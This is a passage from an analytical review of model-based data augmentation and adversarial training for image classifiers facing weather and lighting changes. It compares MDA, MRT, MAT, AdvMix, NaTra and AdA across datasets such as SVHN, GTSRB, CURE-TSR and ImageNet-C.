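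That leaves two usable comparisons with AugMix. MDA is better by 6.5 points on frost, and AugMix is better by 4.5 points on fog. The fog result is more interesting because MDA used a generator trained on the same fog as in the test, while AugMix's training included no fog.

### Two conditions at once

For the third experiment, Robey and colleagues trained a separate generator for each of two conditions and chained the generators with a shared δ. For example, if the two changes were from dim to bright and from low to high contrast, the classifier would train on labelled pictures that were dim or had low contrast, then be tested on pictures that were both bright and high in contrast. Each change had been used to train one of the generators, so only the combination was meant to be new.

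| Dataset | Changes between training and test | Ordinary training | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Brighter, higher contrast | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| SVHN | Brighter, lower contrast | 13.6 | 49.9 |
| ImageNet | Brighter, snow | 53.3 | 58.3 |
| ImageNet | Brighter, fog | 50.3 | 58.8 |
| ImageNet | Lower contrast, fog | 8.4 | 23.2 |

MDA's largest gain, 36.3 points, is on house numbers that are bright and low in contrast, such as pale digits on a pale wall. Ordinary training scored 13.6% on them, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. MDA got about half of them right.

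The combination may not have been new in the SVHN tests. Robey and colleagues write that neither method had access to pictures with both changes during training, but also that they gathered those pictures by filtering the SVHN training set. A collection of bright training pictures will normally include some that also have high contrast. Unless they removed those pictures first, which they do not describe doing, the brightness generator could have learned from them, though without labels.

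The ImageNet tests are cleaner in this respect because Robey and colleagues made the combined pictures themselves, applying two ImageNet-C effects one after the other. They used the mildest severity for all three pairs in the table, which probably explains why ordinary training scored 53.3% on brightness and snow together here but only 20.9% on snow alone in the previous experiment. The gain of 5.0 points on that pair is small enough that the additional weight updates could account for it.

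Low contrast and fog are the hardest pair, because fog reduces contrast even further. With both effects at their mildest, MDA nearly tripled the accuracy, but only to 23.2%, which is far too low to be usable.

The only baseline in this experiment is ordinary training. For brightness and contrast, an obvious alternative that needs less computation is to rescale every picture to the same average brightness and range of pixel values before classifying it. That would remove much of the difference between a dim house number and a bright one. Snow and fog are harder to undo, because flakes cover parts of the object and fog thickens with distance, so a learned generator can help more with them.

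### Reusing a generator on another dataset

A generator would be much more useful if people could train it once and apply it to new datasets. Robey and colleagues give the example of learning the change from day to night on European signs and using it for American signs, for which no night pictures are available. To test this, they trained the generator, G, on one dataset and used it to train a classifier on clear pictures from a second dataset. They then tested the classifier on pictures from the second dataset that showed the same type of change G had learned. The table shows six of their nine tests.

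| Generator learned on | Classifier's dataset | Change | Ordinary training | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | CURE-TSR | Darkening | 47.6 | 73.0 |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-C | CURE-TSR | Snow | 52.0 | 59.4 |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-C | CURE-TSR | Brightening | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| SVHN | MNIST-m (digits on photographs) | Loss of colour | 76.1 | 77.1 |
| MNIST | K-MNIST (Japanese characters) | Blue background to red | 47.9 | 89.1 |
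| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Blue background to red | 69.3 | 81.4 |

The biggest gain was on the easiest change, a new background colour. A generator that learned from handwritten digits to turn blue backgrounds red also worked on Japanese characters, where it raised accuracy by 41 points. It helped with pictures of clothing too, although Robey notes that those lost some detail. Recolouring a plain background takes only a few lines of code, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method handles snow.

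Among the realistic changes, darkening produced the most impressive result. The generator learned from camera pictures of German signs, and training on its renderings improved a classifier's recognition of artificially darkened Belgian and computer-generated signs by 25.4 points. But the early CURE-TSR classifiers, which rescaled each picture's brightness, lost only a few percent to darkening. The ordinarily trained classifier, which scored 47.6%, therefore seems to have lacked this rescaling, and a fairer test would include it.

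A generator that is good at one lighting change may also be of little use for the opposite one. The thesis also reports a test of whether a GTSRB brightness generator helps with overexposed CURE-TSR signs. Ordinary training scored 66.0%, and the methods based on random draws scored between 65.9% and 66.6%. Only MAT did clearly better, at 72.8%.

The snow result is the most informative one for using a generator outdoors. MRT gained 7.4 points on CURE-TSR when the generator had learned snow from ImageNet-C, and 22.0 points, reaching 74.0%, when it had learned CURE-TSR's own snow. About two thirds of the benefit disappeared when the snow came from different software, and real snow may differ from either kind of simulated snow by more than the two differ from each other.

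The two accounts of these transfer tests also differ on which method produced which score. Robey and colleagues list the 73.0% for darkening under MRT, for which they normally used ten draws. Robey's thesis lists the same 73.0% under MRT with one draw, and gives 71.4% for ten draws. A single draw leaves no alternatives to select from, so if the thesis is right, the best result came from random sampling. For the five background-colour tests, the scores listed under MDA in 2020 appear in the thesis under MRT with ten draws. The norm-bounded scores are also the same in both accounts, although the stated pixel budget is 8/255 in one and 0.3 in the other, which is nearly ten times as much. These discrepancies don't affect the conclusion that the generator helped, but they make the scores poor evidence for preferring one training algorithm to another.

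### Other classifiers and later work

Most of these results come from very small networks, so it is unclear how much a better classifier would gain. Robey tried four designs on SVHN, training on pictures of medium brightness and testing on dark ones. With two convolutional layers, ordinary training scored 49.3% and MRT with ten draws scored 77.1%. Adding a third convolutional layer raised those scores to 59.6% and 82.5%, which reduced the gain from MRT from 27.8 points to 22.9. The other two designs showed a similar pattern. This suggests that part of the gain makes up for a weak classifier, but even the largest of the four networks is too small by current standards to show what would happen with a modern one.

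One chapter of the thesis also applies learned generators beyond weather and lighting, to benchmarks that include microscope images of cells from different hospitals, and reports improvements of up to thirty points over earlier methods. Its training method differs in requiring the classifier to respond consistently when G changes an image, instead of simply adding the renderings to the training set. This is further evidence that the generators are useful, but it comes from the same research group.

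That chapter also cites a large comparison of methods for coping with new kinds of data, in which none did significantly better than carefully implemented ordinary training. The comparison did not cover the weather experiments, but it is a good reason to be wary of large gains over a single simple baseline. In 2026, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues independently checked part of the CURE-TSR evidence by running the same three algorithms on the dataset's snow and rain images.

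## Whether worst-case search beats random sampling

MDA, MRT and MAT train on images from the same generator, so comparing them shows whether searching for difficult weather helps. MDA draws δ at random, MRT keeps the worst of several random draws, and MAT uses gradient ascent to find a δ that increases the loss, which takes the most computation. The search is worth the extra computation only if it trains a better classifier than random weather does.

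### The 2020 comparison

Robey and colleagues compared the three algorithms under unsupervised domain adaptation. In this setting, the algorithms have labelled pictures in one condition and unlabelled pictures in another, and are tested on new pictures in the second condition. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Change | Ordinary training | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
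| SVHN | Brighter | 30.5 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| SVHN | Higher contrast | 55.9 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| GTSRB | Brighter | 40.3 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| GTSRB | Higher contrast | 44.5 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 55.1 |
| CURE-TSR | Snow | 52.0 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| CURE-TSR | Haze | 57.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
| CURE-TSR | Rain | 62.6 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |

On average, MDA gains 19.5 points over ordinary training, MRT 20.4 and MAT 15.2. MAT does much worse than the other two on both house-number tests and on GTSRB contrast, leads by 14 points on GTSRB brightness, and is close to them in snow, haze and rain.

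The oddest result is on SVHN contrast, where MAT does slightly worse than ordinary training even though random draws from the same kind of generator add 18 points. The cause must be the values of δ that the search picks. It may keep picking the same few extreme renderings, so the classifier trains on little variety. Robey and colleagues suggest using MDA or MRT when a condition occurs at many different levels and MAT when there is a single difficult condition. This rule is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and it's hard to say in advance which description fits a change such as brighter house numbers.

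MAT won on GTSRB brightness, and in Robey's thesis it was also the only method that clearly helped with overexposed CURE-TSR signs. In both cases the generator had learned brightness from GTSRB. If strong glare lies near the corners of the cube of δ values, MAT's search can find it where random draws would mostly miss it. By the same reasoning, MAT should also have won on GTSRB contrast, but it lost by 14 points. And if MAT's advantage comes from reaching extreme values of δ, a wider range of δ might give MDA the same advantage with much less computation.

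Random sampling also did well when Robey and colleagues applied generators trained on one dataset to another. MDA beat MAT in six of the nine tests, by up to 4.6 points, and tied in one. MAT won the other two by less than a point each. The paper and the thesis differ on which of these scores belong to MDA and which to MRT, but both methods sample at random, so either way the scores compare random sampling with MAT.

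### More search, lower accuracy

If a classifier needs difficult renderings, a longer search for them should help. Robey and colleagues tested this on the change from dark to bright house numbers by varying k, the number of gradient steps in MAT, random draws in MRT, and rendered copies in MDA.

| k | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 81.9 |
| 5 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 75.6 |
| 10 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 75.7 |
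| 20 | 80.3 | 83.2 | 79.9 |
| 50 | 79.7 | 82.5 | 76.3 |

MAT's accuracy falls from 81.9% with one step to about 76% with five, ten or 50. Robey and colleagues suggest that more steps find more challenging conditions, which would mean that a better search made a worse classifier. But the decline isn't steady, since accuracy is 79.9% with 20 steps.

In the first row, where k = 1, MRT and MDA are the same algorithm, because the worst of one random draw is just that draw. Their scores still differ by half a point, which gives a sense of the noise. MRT's two-point rise from one draw to 20 is therefore probably real but small, especially as 50 draws did slightly worse than 20.

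One-step MAT starts every search at δ = 0, so unless the step is large, the classifier sees almost the same rendering of an image each time. It still worked as well as training on random variations. For this change, most of the benefit seems to come from training on bright pictures at all.

The two tables report different accuracies for the same brightness change on SVHN. MRT reaches 70.9% and MAT 52.2% in the first table, compared with 82.6% and 75.7% in the second at the default of ten draws or steps. The gap between the methods shrinks from 18.7 points to 6.9. Something in the set-up must have changed, but Robey and colleagues do not explain what. Sampling is more accurate in both tables, but it is unclear by how much.

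### Snow and rain with repeated runs

Neither 2020 table shows how much the scores vary between training runs. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained every classifier five times with different random seeds, which makes their comparison more reliable. They used the 19,610 clean training images of CURE-TSR, a MUNIT generator, and the same small classifier architecture as Robey and colleagues. They trained the model-based methods at severity 2 and at severity 5, then tested them on clean images and on all five levels of snow and rain. The table shows accuracy at level 5, the heaviest.

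| Method | Snow, trained at severity 5 | Rain, trained at severity 5 | Rain, trained at severity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 76.1 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| MAT | 75.8 | 62.8 | 70.2 |

In snow, the search made almost no difference, with MRT scoring 76.2% and MAT and MDA scoring nearly the same. In rain, MAT scored about four points higher than MDA at both training severities, while MRT trained at severity 5 scored 59.5%, close to MDA.

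Martínez-Martínez and colleagues then compared the best version of MDA with the best version of MAT at level 5, on accuracy and calibration in each kind of weather. They used Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than the variation between runs would explain. Of the four comparisons, only the one for accuracy in rain showed a significant difference (p = 0.016), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear by chance 1.6% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

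They conclude that MDA matches MAT with less computation "without incurring a statistically significant drop in performance". This is too generous to MDA, since the one significant result is a loss of 4.1 points in the harder weather. But the evidence for that loss is not strong. With four tests, the p-value threshold for calling any one of them significant should be nearer 0.0125, and the choice of severity 2 for rain was also based on the test results.

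MDA and MAT did not differ significantly in snow accuracy or rain calibration, but the confidence intervals are more informative. For accuracy in snow, the interval runs from MDA being 1.9 points better to MAT being 1.3 points better, so the two methods are close. For calibration in rain, it runs from MDA being 2.2 points better to MAT being 5.4 points better, so MAT could have a sizeable advantage.

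These intervals imply a standard deviation between runs of about one point of accuracy in heavy snow and two in heavy rain. Two runs of the same method in heavy rain would therefore often differ by two or three points. If the 2020 scores varied as much, the small differences between MDA, MRT and MAT on CURE-TSR are little evidence that one method is better than another. The gaps of 14 to 19 points on SVHN and GTSRB are much too large to be explained by this variation.

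The two hybrids, which start the gradient search from a random δ or an already difficult one, brought no clear gain. In the heaviest rain, MRAT scored 60.1% against MAT's 62.8%, although MRAT should find difficult conditions more reliably. The difference could be due to chance, but like the test of k on SVHN, this result gives no reason to spend more compute on a stronger search.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also ranked the methods by accuracy and calibration at every severity level and averaged the reciprocals of the ranks. MAT trained at severity 5 came first with 0.506, and four of the top five methods used gradient search. This score counts first place as 1 and second place as 0.5 however small the lead is, so it suggests only that MAT is often slightly ahead.

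### Severity and calibration

The severity used in training mattered more than the search did. Training at severity 2 instead of 5 raised accuracy in the heaviest rain by 7.4 points for MAT and 6.9 for MDA, while switching from MDA to MAT added only about four points. In snow, training at severity 5 was instead two or three points better for MRT and for MDAT, the hybrid with a random start.

Surprisingly, training on mild rain prepares a classifier better for heavy rain than training on heavier rain does. Comparing Robey's thesis with the 2020 paper shows a similar reversal for ordinary training, which did better on the heaviest rain after level 1 examples than after level 2. That result alone looked like a faulty run, but a second group has found the same pattern, so it may be a property of CURE-TSR's rain, which covers much of the picture even at the mildest level. When the rain hides a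 sign, the image still has the sign's label, so the classifier can only learn to guess. Snow evidently leaves more of the sign visible.

This comparison effectively picks the severity from the final test results, which someone building a real system could not do. They would need a separate set of labelled pictures taken in heavy rain, and they would be using a generator because such pictures are scarce.

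The generator also improved calibration. At level 5, ordinary training had an ECE above 30% in both snow and rain, while the model-based methods trained at severity 5 had about 20% in snow and 20 to 22% in rain. In rain, calibration improved more than accuracy. MDA trained at severity 5 was only 1.3 points more accurate than ordinary training, but its ECE was roughly ten points lower, so the training mainly reduced its confidence. Milder training gave slightly better calibration in mild weather. On level 2 snow, MAT had an ECE of 3.6% after training at severity 2 and 4.1% after training at severity 5.

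An ECE of 20% is still poor, and choosing MAT over MDA doesn't fix that. If the error is all overconfidence, a classifier that gets 76% of heavy-snow signs right has an average confidence of about 96%.

These results come from one dataset, two kinds of simulated weather, one generator design and a very small classifier. The baselines' training data included no snow or rain, while the generator was trained on pictures of both, so part of the improvement over ordinary training may come from the additional data. The comparison of MAT with MDA does not have this problem, since both use the generator.

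AugMix did especially badly, with 29.7% accuracy and an ECE of 54.6% in the heaviest rain. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues had replaced its consistency loss with plain cross-entropy to match the other methods, so the result doesn't test AugMix as originally designed. An earlier study by Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres, *Towards robustness to natural variations and distribution shift* (2024), compared AugMix, the model-based methods and the hybrids on changes in brightness and contrast. *From Snow to Rain* reports that AugMix equalled or beat the others on accuracy in that study, while MAT often had the lowest calibration error. A learned generator may be unnecessary for changes that simple, with or without a worst-case search.

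### Why the answer depends on the test

Suppose the weather at test time follows a distribution P over δ. The average loss on the test is then

E_{x,y} E_{δ∼P}[ loss(G(x, δ), y; w) ]

If MDA draws δ from P, it minimises the average loss over P, so with enough data and training, no other method can achieve a lower average loss. MAT instead minimises the loss under the worst δ for each image. Where the two aims conflict, MAT produces a higher loss than MDA in common weather and a lower loss in rare weather.

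MAT can still beat random sampling on an ordinary test if the random draws in training are milder than the test weather, because the search then moves the training images closer to the test conditions. This explanation fits the heavy-rain result at training severity 2, and perhaps the GTSRB brightness result. In snow at severity 5, the random draws already matched the test, and the search brought no improvement. A network may also learn faster from difficult images, which would help MAT when training time is limited.

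When a classifier is tested by searching for images it gets wrong, MAT, not MDA, has the right objective. Wong and Kolter found that, on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, searching during training helped only against an attacker who also searched. Weather isn't chosen to fool a classifier, so for most uses the average over realistic weather seems a better target than the worst image a generator can make. The worst case matters more if a single failure would be very harmful or if P is unknown.

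### Objectives between the average and the worst case

The choice need not be all or nothing. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a measure with a dial, the q-norm of the loss. With a variation model in place of the pixel noise they mostly studied, it is

( E_δ[ loss(G(x, δ), y; w)^q ] )^(1/q)

At q = 1, this expression is the average loss over random δ. Raising losses to a higher power gives the large ones more influence, and as q goes to infinity the expression approaches the maximum loss.

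The measurements cover three CIFAR-10 classifiers under pixel noise of at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column of the table gives the highest loss that a projected gradient descent (PGD) search found for each image, averaged over images.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
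| Norm-bounded adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The classifier trained on random noise has the lowest loss at q = 1 and q = 10, and the adversarially trained one has the lowest from q = 100 upwards. Each does best on the kind of test it was trained for. The adversarially trained classifier's loss changes little with q, but its average loss is much higher.

Random draws estimate the norm poorly when q is large, because they rarely include the few values of δ that dominate it. Rice and colleagues start by sampling δ from the ordinary noise distribution, then gradually shift towards high-loss values by sampling in proportion to loss^t, with t rising from 0 to q. They estimate the norm as the geometric mean of the losses of these samples.

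Another of their experiments varied only a few numbers, which controlled flips, rotation, scale and cropping, instead of adding noise to every pixel. A weather generator with two or eight coordinates is much more like this than like pixel noise. At q = 1,000, the random-sampling estimate is almost the same as the highest loss among the 500 draws. For an ordinarily trained classifier it was 3.9, about 69% of the highest loss found by a guided search (5.6). With pixel noise, which has thousands of parameters, it was 1.2, only 7% of the highest loss found by guided search (18.1). This difference probably explains much of why sampling competes so well with MAT, although gradient search is clearly better in norm-bounded training.

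Training on the q-norm takes a lot of computation because every estimate needs many samples. On MNIST, a classifier trained at q = 1,000 had an average loss of 0.024 and a worst-case loss of 1.646, compared with 0.032 and 7.363 for training on random noise. Both losses fell, so average and worst-case performance don't have to conflict. But norm-bounded training reduced the worst-case loss to 0.270, and Rice and colleagues found that q-norm training needed too much computation to work well on CIFAR-10.

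Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, replaced q with a number that is easier to interpret. They choose a tolerance ρ, such as 1%, and ignore that share of the perturbations. The quantity to minimise, which they call the ρ-essential supremum, is

u(ρ) = the smallest u for which P_δ[ loss(G(x, δ), y; w) > u ] ≤ ρ

This is again the version for a variation model. At ρ = 0 it is the worst case, apart from conditions with zero probability. A quantile like this is difficult to minimise by gradient steps, so they use an upper bound, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share ρ of the draws:

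CVaR = min_α [ α + E_δ[ max(loss − α, 0) ] / ρ ]

The program draws several random values of δ and adjusts the threshold α until about a fraction ρ of the losses lies above it. It then updates the classifier using only those draws. With ten draws and ρ = 0.1, the estimate is the highest of the ten losses. MRT with ten draws also uses the highest loss if it selects separately for each image, so it already falls between the average and the worst case.

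To see how these objectives differ, suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.2 in 95% of weather conditions and 4.0 in the other 5%.

| Objective | Value |
|---|---|
| Average, as in MDA | 0.39 |
| q-norm, q = 2 | 0.92 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 2.96 |
| Expected highest of ten draws, as in MRT | 1.72 |
| ρ-essential supremum, ρ = 5% | 0.20 |
| CVaR, ρ = 10% | 2.10 |
| Maximum, as in an ideal MAT | 4.00 |

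With ρ at 5%, the bad weather has no effect on the ρ-essential supremum. At 4%, the supremum would jump to 4.0. CVaR changes more smoothly with ρ and still reflects the bad weather.

On CIFAR-10 with pixel noise of up to 8/255, Robey, Chamon and colleagues measured the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under at least 99% of random noise. Their method scored 88.6%, compared with 82.9% for the best adversarial method and 79.2% for ordinary training. It also kept 93.8% accuracy on clean images, about nine points more than that adversarial method. Against noise found by a PGD search, however, its accuracy was only 0.71%, below the 1.25% for ordinary training. A classifier can therefore withstand 99% of random noise on most images and still fail on nearly all of them when the noise is chosen to cause errors.

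The theory from Robey, Chamon and colleagues makes ignoring the worst perturbations look more beneficial than it would be for weather. They prove that, in a simple two-class problem, the accuracy lost by protecting against all but a tiny share of perturbations shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows. This happens because almost all the random noise in a high-dimensional ball has very little effect in any one direction. For a linear classifier on images with 3,072 pixel values, ignoring the worst 1% of the noise is equivalent to shrinking the ball to 4% of its radius. The figure is 69% in eight dimensions and 93% in two. When δ has only a few dimensions, protecting against 99% of the weather is therefore nearly as demanding as protecting against all of it. They left learned variation models to later work.

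Others have since found different ways to choose a middle ground between random sampling and worst-case search. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) replaces the single worst perturbation with a distribution over perturbations. Under one of its penalties, this distribution is spread almost evenly when the penalty is strong and concentrates around the worst case as the penalty weakens.

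Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, search for difficult images with noisy gradient steps, then give the most difficult ones less weight. They report that this consistently improves the probability of a correct answer under random noise. In their formulas, the search favours an image in proportion to exp(c · loss), for a constant c, and the weight is proportional to exp(−c · loss). The two factors cancel, so with many samples per image the method minimises the average loss over random noise, as plain augmentation does. With a single sample there is nothing to reweight, and the difficult image counts in full.

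*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison, covers 13 training methods, using 229 models on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training did better than the methods designed for probabilistic robustness, even on probabilistic robustness. This conflicts with the CIFAR-10 result of Robey, Chamon and colleagues. The methods designed for probabilistic robustness were more accurate on clean images and had a smaller gap between training and test performance. These results all concern pixel noise, where random draws are a poor substitute for a search, so they are weak evidence about weather such as snow.

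For weather, a tolerance of 1% is also meaningful only relative to a probability distribution over δ. The worst 1% of the cube of δ values may correspond to a storm that comes every winter or to an image that no camera would ever record. Choosing ρ sensibly would require an estimate of how common each value of δ is where the classifier will be used. MDA needs the same estimate for its average to be meaningful.

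## Searching StyleGAN, image-to-image networks and diffusion models

Most of the weather results so far come from MUNIT, a small translator that must be retrained for each new condition. Larger generators and ready-made image networks can alter a picture in many more ways, but they have no short δ that controls only the weather. To search one of them, researchers have to choose which of its thousands or millions of numbers to vary and find another way to keep the label correct.

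### Searching the fine layers of StyleGAN

StyleGAN is a GAN that builds an image from a coarse grid to full resolution. One network turns 512 random numbers into a style vector, and a second network generates the image from style vectors. In the version for faces, the second network takes 18 style vectors of 512 numbers each. The vectors for the early layers control large features such as pose, and those for the later layers mainly control the colour scheme. Giving the later layers vectors from a different photograph applies that photograph's colours to the face.

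Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, used this property to build a variation model:

G(x, δ) = Dec(c(x), δ)

Here c(x) is the coarse part of the code for photograph x, and δ is a new fine part. The published implementation keeps eight vectors and replaces ten, so δ has 5,120 numbers, compared with two or eight in the MUNIT experiments. The method, AdvMix, doesn't need a separate collection of photographs for each condition, because StyleGAN learns from one pool of faces. δ covers whatever fine-scale differences that pool contains, such as skin tone, make-up and the colour of the light.

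The label stays correct only if it does not depend on the fine part. This is reasonable to assume for "smiling" but not for "wearing make-up", because the search could add make-up without changing the label. Traffic signs would be difficult because their colours carry meaning. Darkness and haze might suit the fine layers, while snow on the ground would probably involve the coarse ones too. Gowal and colleagues tested digits and faces, not weather.

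For each image, the search draws a random style and takes seven gradient steps, which may move each entry of δ by at most 0.03. It repeats this from five random styles and keeps the image with the highest loss. The starting styles come from the distribution that StyleGAN trained on and can fall anywhere in it, while the fixed cube that Robey and colleagues used covers only its centre. However, each gradient search explores only a tiny region around its starting style.

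The clearest results come from coloured digits. Gowal and colleagues trained StyleGAN on red, green and blue digits, varying the share that were red. They then used it to recolour the training digits of a linear classifier, choosing styles either at random or by the search. The table gives the classifier's percentage accuracy on randomly coloured test digits.

| Digits in StyleGAN's training set | Random styles | Search |
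|---|---|---|
| Unbiased colours | 88.55 | 85.07 |
| 99% red | 83.18 | 85.02 |
| 99.9% red | 53.56 | 85.00 |

When only one digit in a thousand was green or blue, random styles rarely produced those colours and accuracy fell sharply, while the search kept it at 85%. Weather photographs may well have the same problem, since blizzards are rare in most collections. But random styles did better than the search when the colours were not biased towards red. Anyone who knows which condition is rare could therefore balance the generator's training images instead of searching, which is simpler and was more accurate in this test.

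The experiments on faces used CelebA, a collection of photographs labelled with 40 attributes. The next table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs and accuracy after a search with 10 starts of 20 steps each. Gowal and colleagues do not name the hardest of their four attributes.

| Training | Smiling, ordinary | Smiling, searched | Hardest attribute, ordinary | Hardest attribute, searched |
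|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.2 | 18.6 | 78.1 | 0.2 |
| Norm-bounded, 4/255 | 91.1 | 60.9 | 76.6 | 9.7 |
| Random styles | 90.4 | 23.5 | 76.4 | 0.4 |
| AdvMix | 92.3 | 74.6 | 79.5 | 48.0 |

AdvMix also improved accuracy on ordinary photographs, by 1.9 points over random styles for smiling and 3.1 for the hardest attribute. In the snow experiments, by contrast, searching made almost no difference. However, training with random styles used one draw per image and AdvMix used five starts, so some of the gain could come from choosing among draws, as MRT does. Comparing AdvMix with training on the worst of five random styles would have settled this.

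The accuracy of 0.2% after the search is suspicious. Either the ordinary classifier relies almost entirely on colour for that attribute, or the fine layers partly determine the attribute and the search changed the correct answer. Readers cannot tell which, because the attribute is not named. The altered faces suggest a more ordinary fault for smiling. Brighter skin and rosy cheeks made the classifier more likely to label a face as smiling, and Gowal and colleagues suspect that it learned to associate flash photography with people smiling at events.

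### Finding the code of a real photograph

StyleGAN turns codes into images, so a program first has to find a code that reproduces each training photograph, a step called inversion. Gowal and colleagues start from the average style and adjust the code 2,000 times per photograph, each time to reduce the difference between the rendered image and the photograph. They compare both the pixel values and the features that an image-recognition network computes from the two images.

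Many codes can produce nearly the same image, but some give poor results when the fine part changes. So at every step, the program also renders a version with a random fine part and compares its features with the photograph's.

Inverting the 19,610 clean training signs of CURE-TSR would take about 78 million renderings, at two renderings per step. That is four times as many as MRT with ten draws makes in 100 passes through the same images. The program has to invert each sign only once, because it can store the codes.

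Inversion is never exact, and any detail it loses is missing from every rendering, whatever the value of δ. The lost detail might be only an earring on a face, but it might also be what distinguishes a 3 from an 8 on a speed-limit sign. The errors are probably largest for photographs unlike anything in StyleGAN's training set, and unusual photographs are often the ones a classifier most needs to be trained on.

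In *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2021) tried to make inversion faster and more accurate. Their method, NaTra, trains an encoder that returns a code in one pass. For images generated by StyleGAN, the encoder learns to return the code that produced each image. For real photographs, it learns to reduce the difference between the original and the image rebuilt from its code. NaTra then fine-tunes StyleGAN on the target photographs and combines several codes per image, so that each can recover different regions.

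NaTra also restricts its search to directions in latent space that should leave the label unchanged. It looks for directions that each alter one attribute, and a person can move along each one with a slider to see what it does. In the face model, one direction rotates the head and another changes the lightness and background. Both produce realistic images only for values between −2 and 2. This approach would suit lighting well, because a person can check what a direction does before training starts.

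Each image also has its own search radius, which grows until the classifier makes a mistake or the radius reaches a cap. So if the classifier misreads a sign in light snow, it would not be trained on that sign in heavy snow until it improved. This may protect accuracy on ordinary images, but it also keeps the hardest weather out of training for the signs that are hardest to read. NaTra makes the training label less certain as the radius grows, a sensible precaution because a large change may have damaged the image.

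The published results are too unreliable to show whether these ideas help. NaTra's four face-attribute scores without the combined codes (97.56%, 92.29%, 85.65% and 79.47%) are identical to AdvMix's published scores on CelebA. Wang and colleagues list AdvMix as a baseline but give no row under that name, so they may have mislabelled its scores. They also claim an improvement of about 8% over norm-bounded training, but the largest difference in their tables is 2.25 points. On the age attribute, random changes scored higher than the full method, 81.79% against 80.18%.

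### Searching the weights of an image-to-image network

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, do not use a latent code at all. They take a network that turns one image into another, such as a network for increasing resolution, and search for small changes to its weights:

G(x, δ) = c(x; φ + δ)

φ stands for the network's original weights and δ for the change. At δ = 0 the network returns roughly the image it received, and changing the weights adds colour shifts, blur and other distortions. The method, AdversarialAugment or AdA, needs neither inversion nor any pictures of the target weather.

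δ now has as many numbers as the network has weights, which is 1.37 million for the super-resolution network EDSR. To keep the distortions mild, Calian and colleagues limit the change in each layer relative to the size of that layer's weights:

‖δ_i‖₂ ≤ ν · ‖φ_i‖₂ for every layer i

They found that ν = 0.015 worked well for EDSR on CIFAR-10. With this value, a layer whose weights have a norm of 20 can change by at most 0.3.

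This rule limits the weights rather than the picture, so a second safeguard compares each distorted image with the original using structural similarity (SSIM), a score based on local brightness, contrast and structure. If the two differ too much, the program blends them until the difference is acceptable. This helps keep the label correct, but it would also weaken a realistic blizzard, which changes the structure of a picture a great deal.

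Calian and colleagues tested how well such weight changes can imitate known corruptions. For 640 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the δ that best turned each clean image into its corrupted version, the same idea that underlies Wong and Kolter's necessary subset property. The two networks they tested could imitate most of the 15 corruptions well, but not snow or brightness. These results may overstate what AdA can imitate in training, because the test only lightly penalised large weight changes and did not enforce the limit ν.

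The next table gives the error in percent, so lower is better. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and brightness. DeepAugment is a related method that distorts two of the same networks with hand-written random operations instead of a search. The results for AdA alone and those in the last row use EDSR for CIFAR-10 and four networks together for ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10, all corruptions | CIFAR-10, weather | ImageNet, weather |
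|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.37 | 19.75 | 53.05 |
| AdA | 15.47 | 10.80 | 47.08 |
| AugMix | 12.26 | 7.60 | 48.63 |
| DeepAugment | 11.94 | 10.32 | 47.68 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 7.99 | 6.79 | 44.67 |
| AugMix, DeepAugment and AdA | 7.83 | 7.27 | 44.88 |

On its own, AdA cut the weather error on CIFAR-10 by almost half without any examples of weather. AugMix cut it further with simple image edits and no search. DeepAugment, which distorts networks at random, had a weather error within a point of AdA's on both datasets.

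Calian and colleagues emphasise the combination of all three methods, which had the lowest overall error, but adding AdA to the other two slightly raised the weather error on both datasets. On ImageNet, AdA helped mainly with the group of corruptions that includes contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression, where the error fell from 59.13% to 44.34%. AdA is therefore a good general defence against image corruption, but these results give little reason to add it specifically for weather.

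A generator can be useful without imitating a condition closely. A classifier trained with AdA and AugMix had an error of 3.9% on brightened images and 3.74% on clean ones, even though the networks imitated brightness poorly. Its error on snowy images was higher, at 7.7%.

The choice of network also matters. When AdA used a network designed for image compression, the weather error on CIFAR-10 rose to 31.66%, well above the error with ordinary training. Calian and colleagues suspect that this network blurs images too much when they are only 32 pixels wide.

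The same experiments give further reason to doubt the AugMix scores that Robey and colleagues reported on ImageNet-C, some of which were below chance. In these experiments, AugMix lowered the weather error on ImageNet by more than four points with the same type of 50-layer network.

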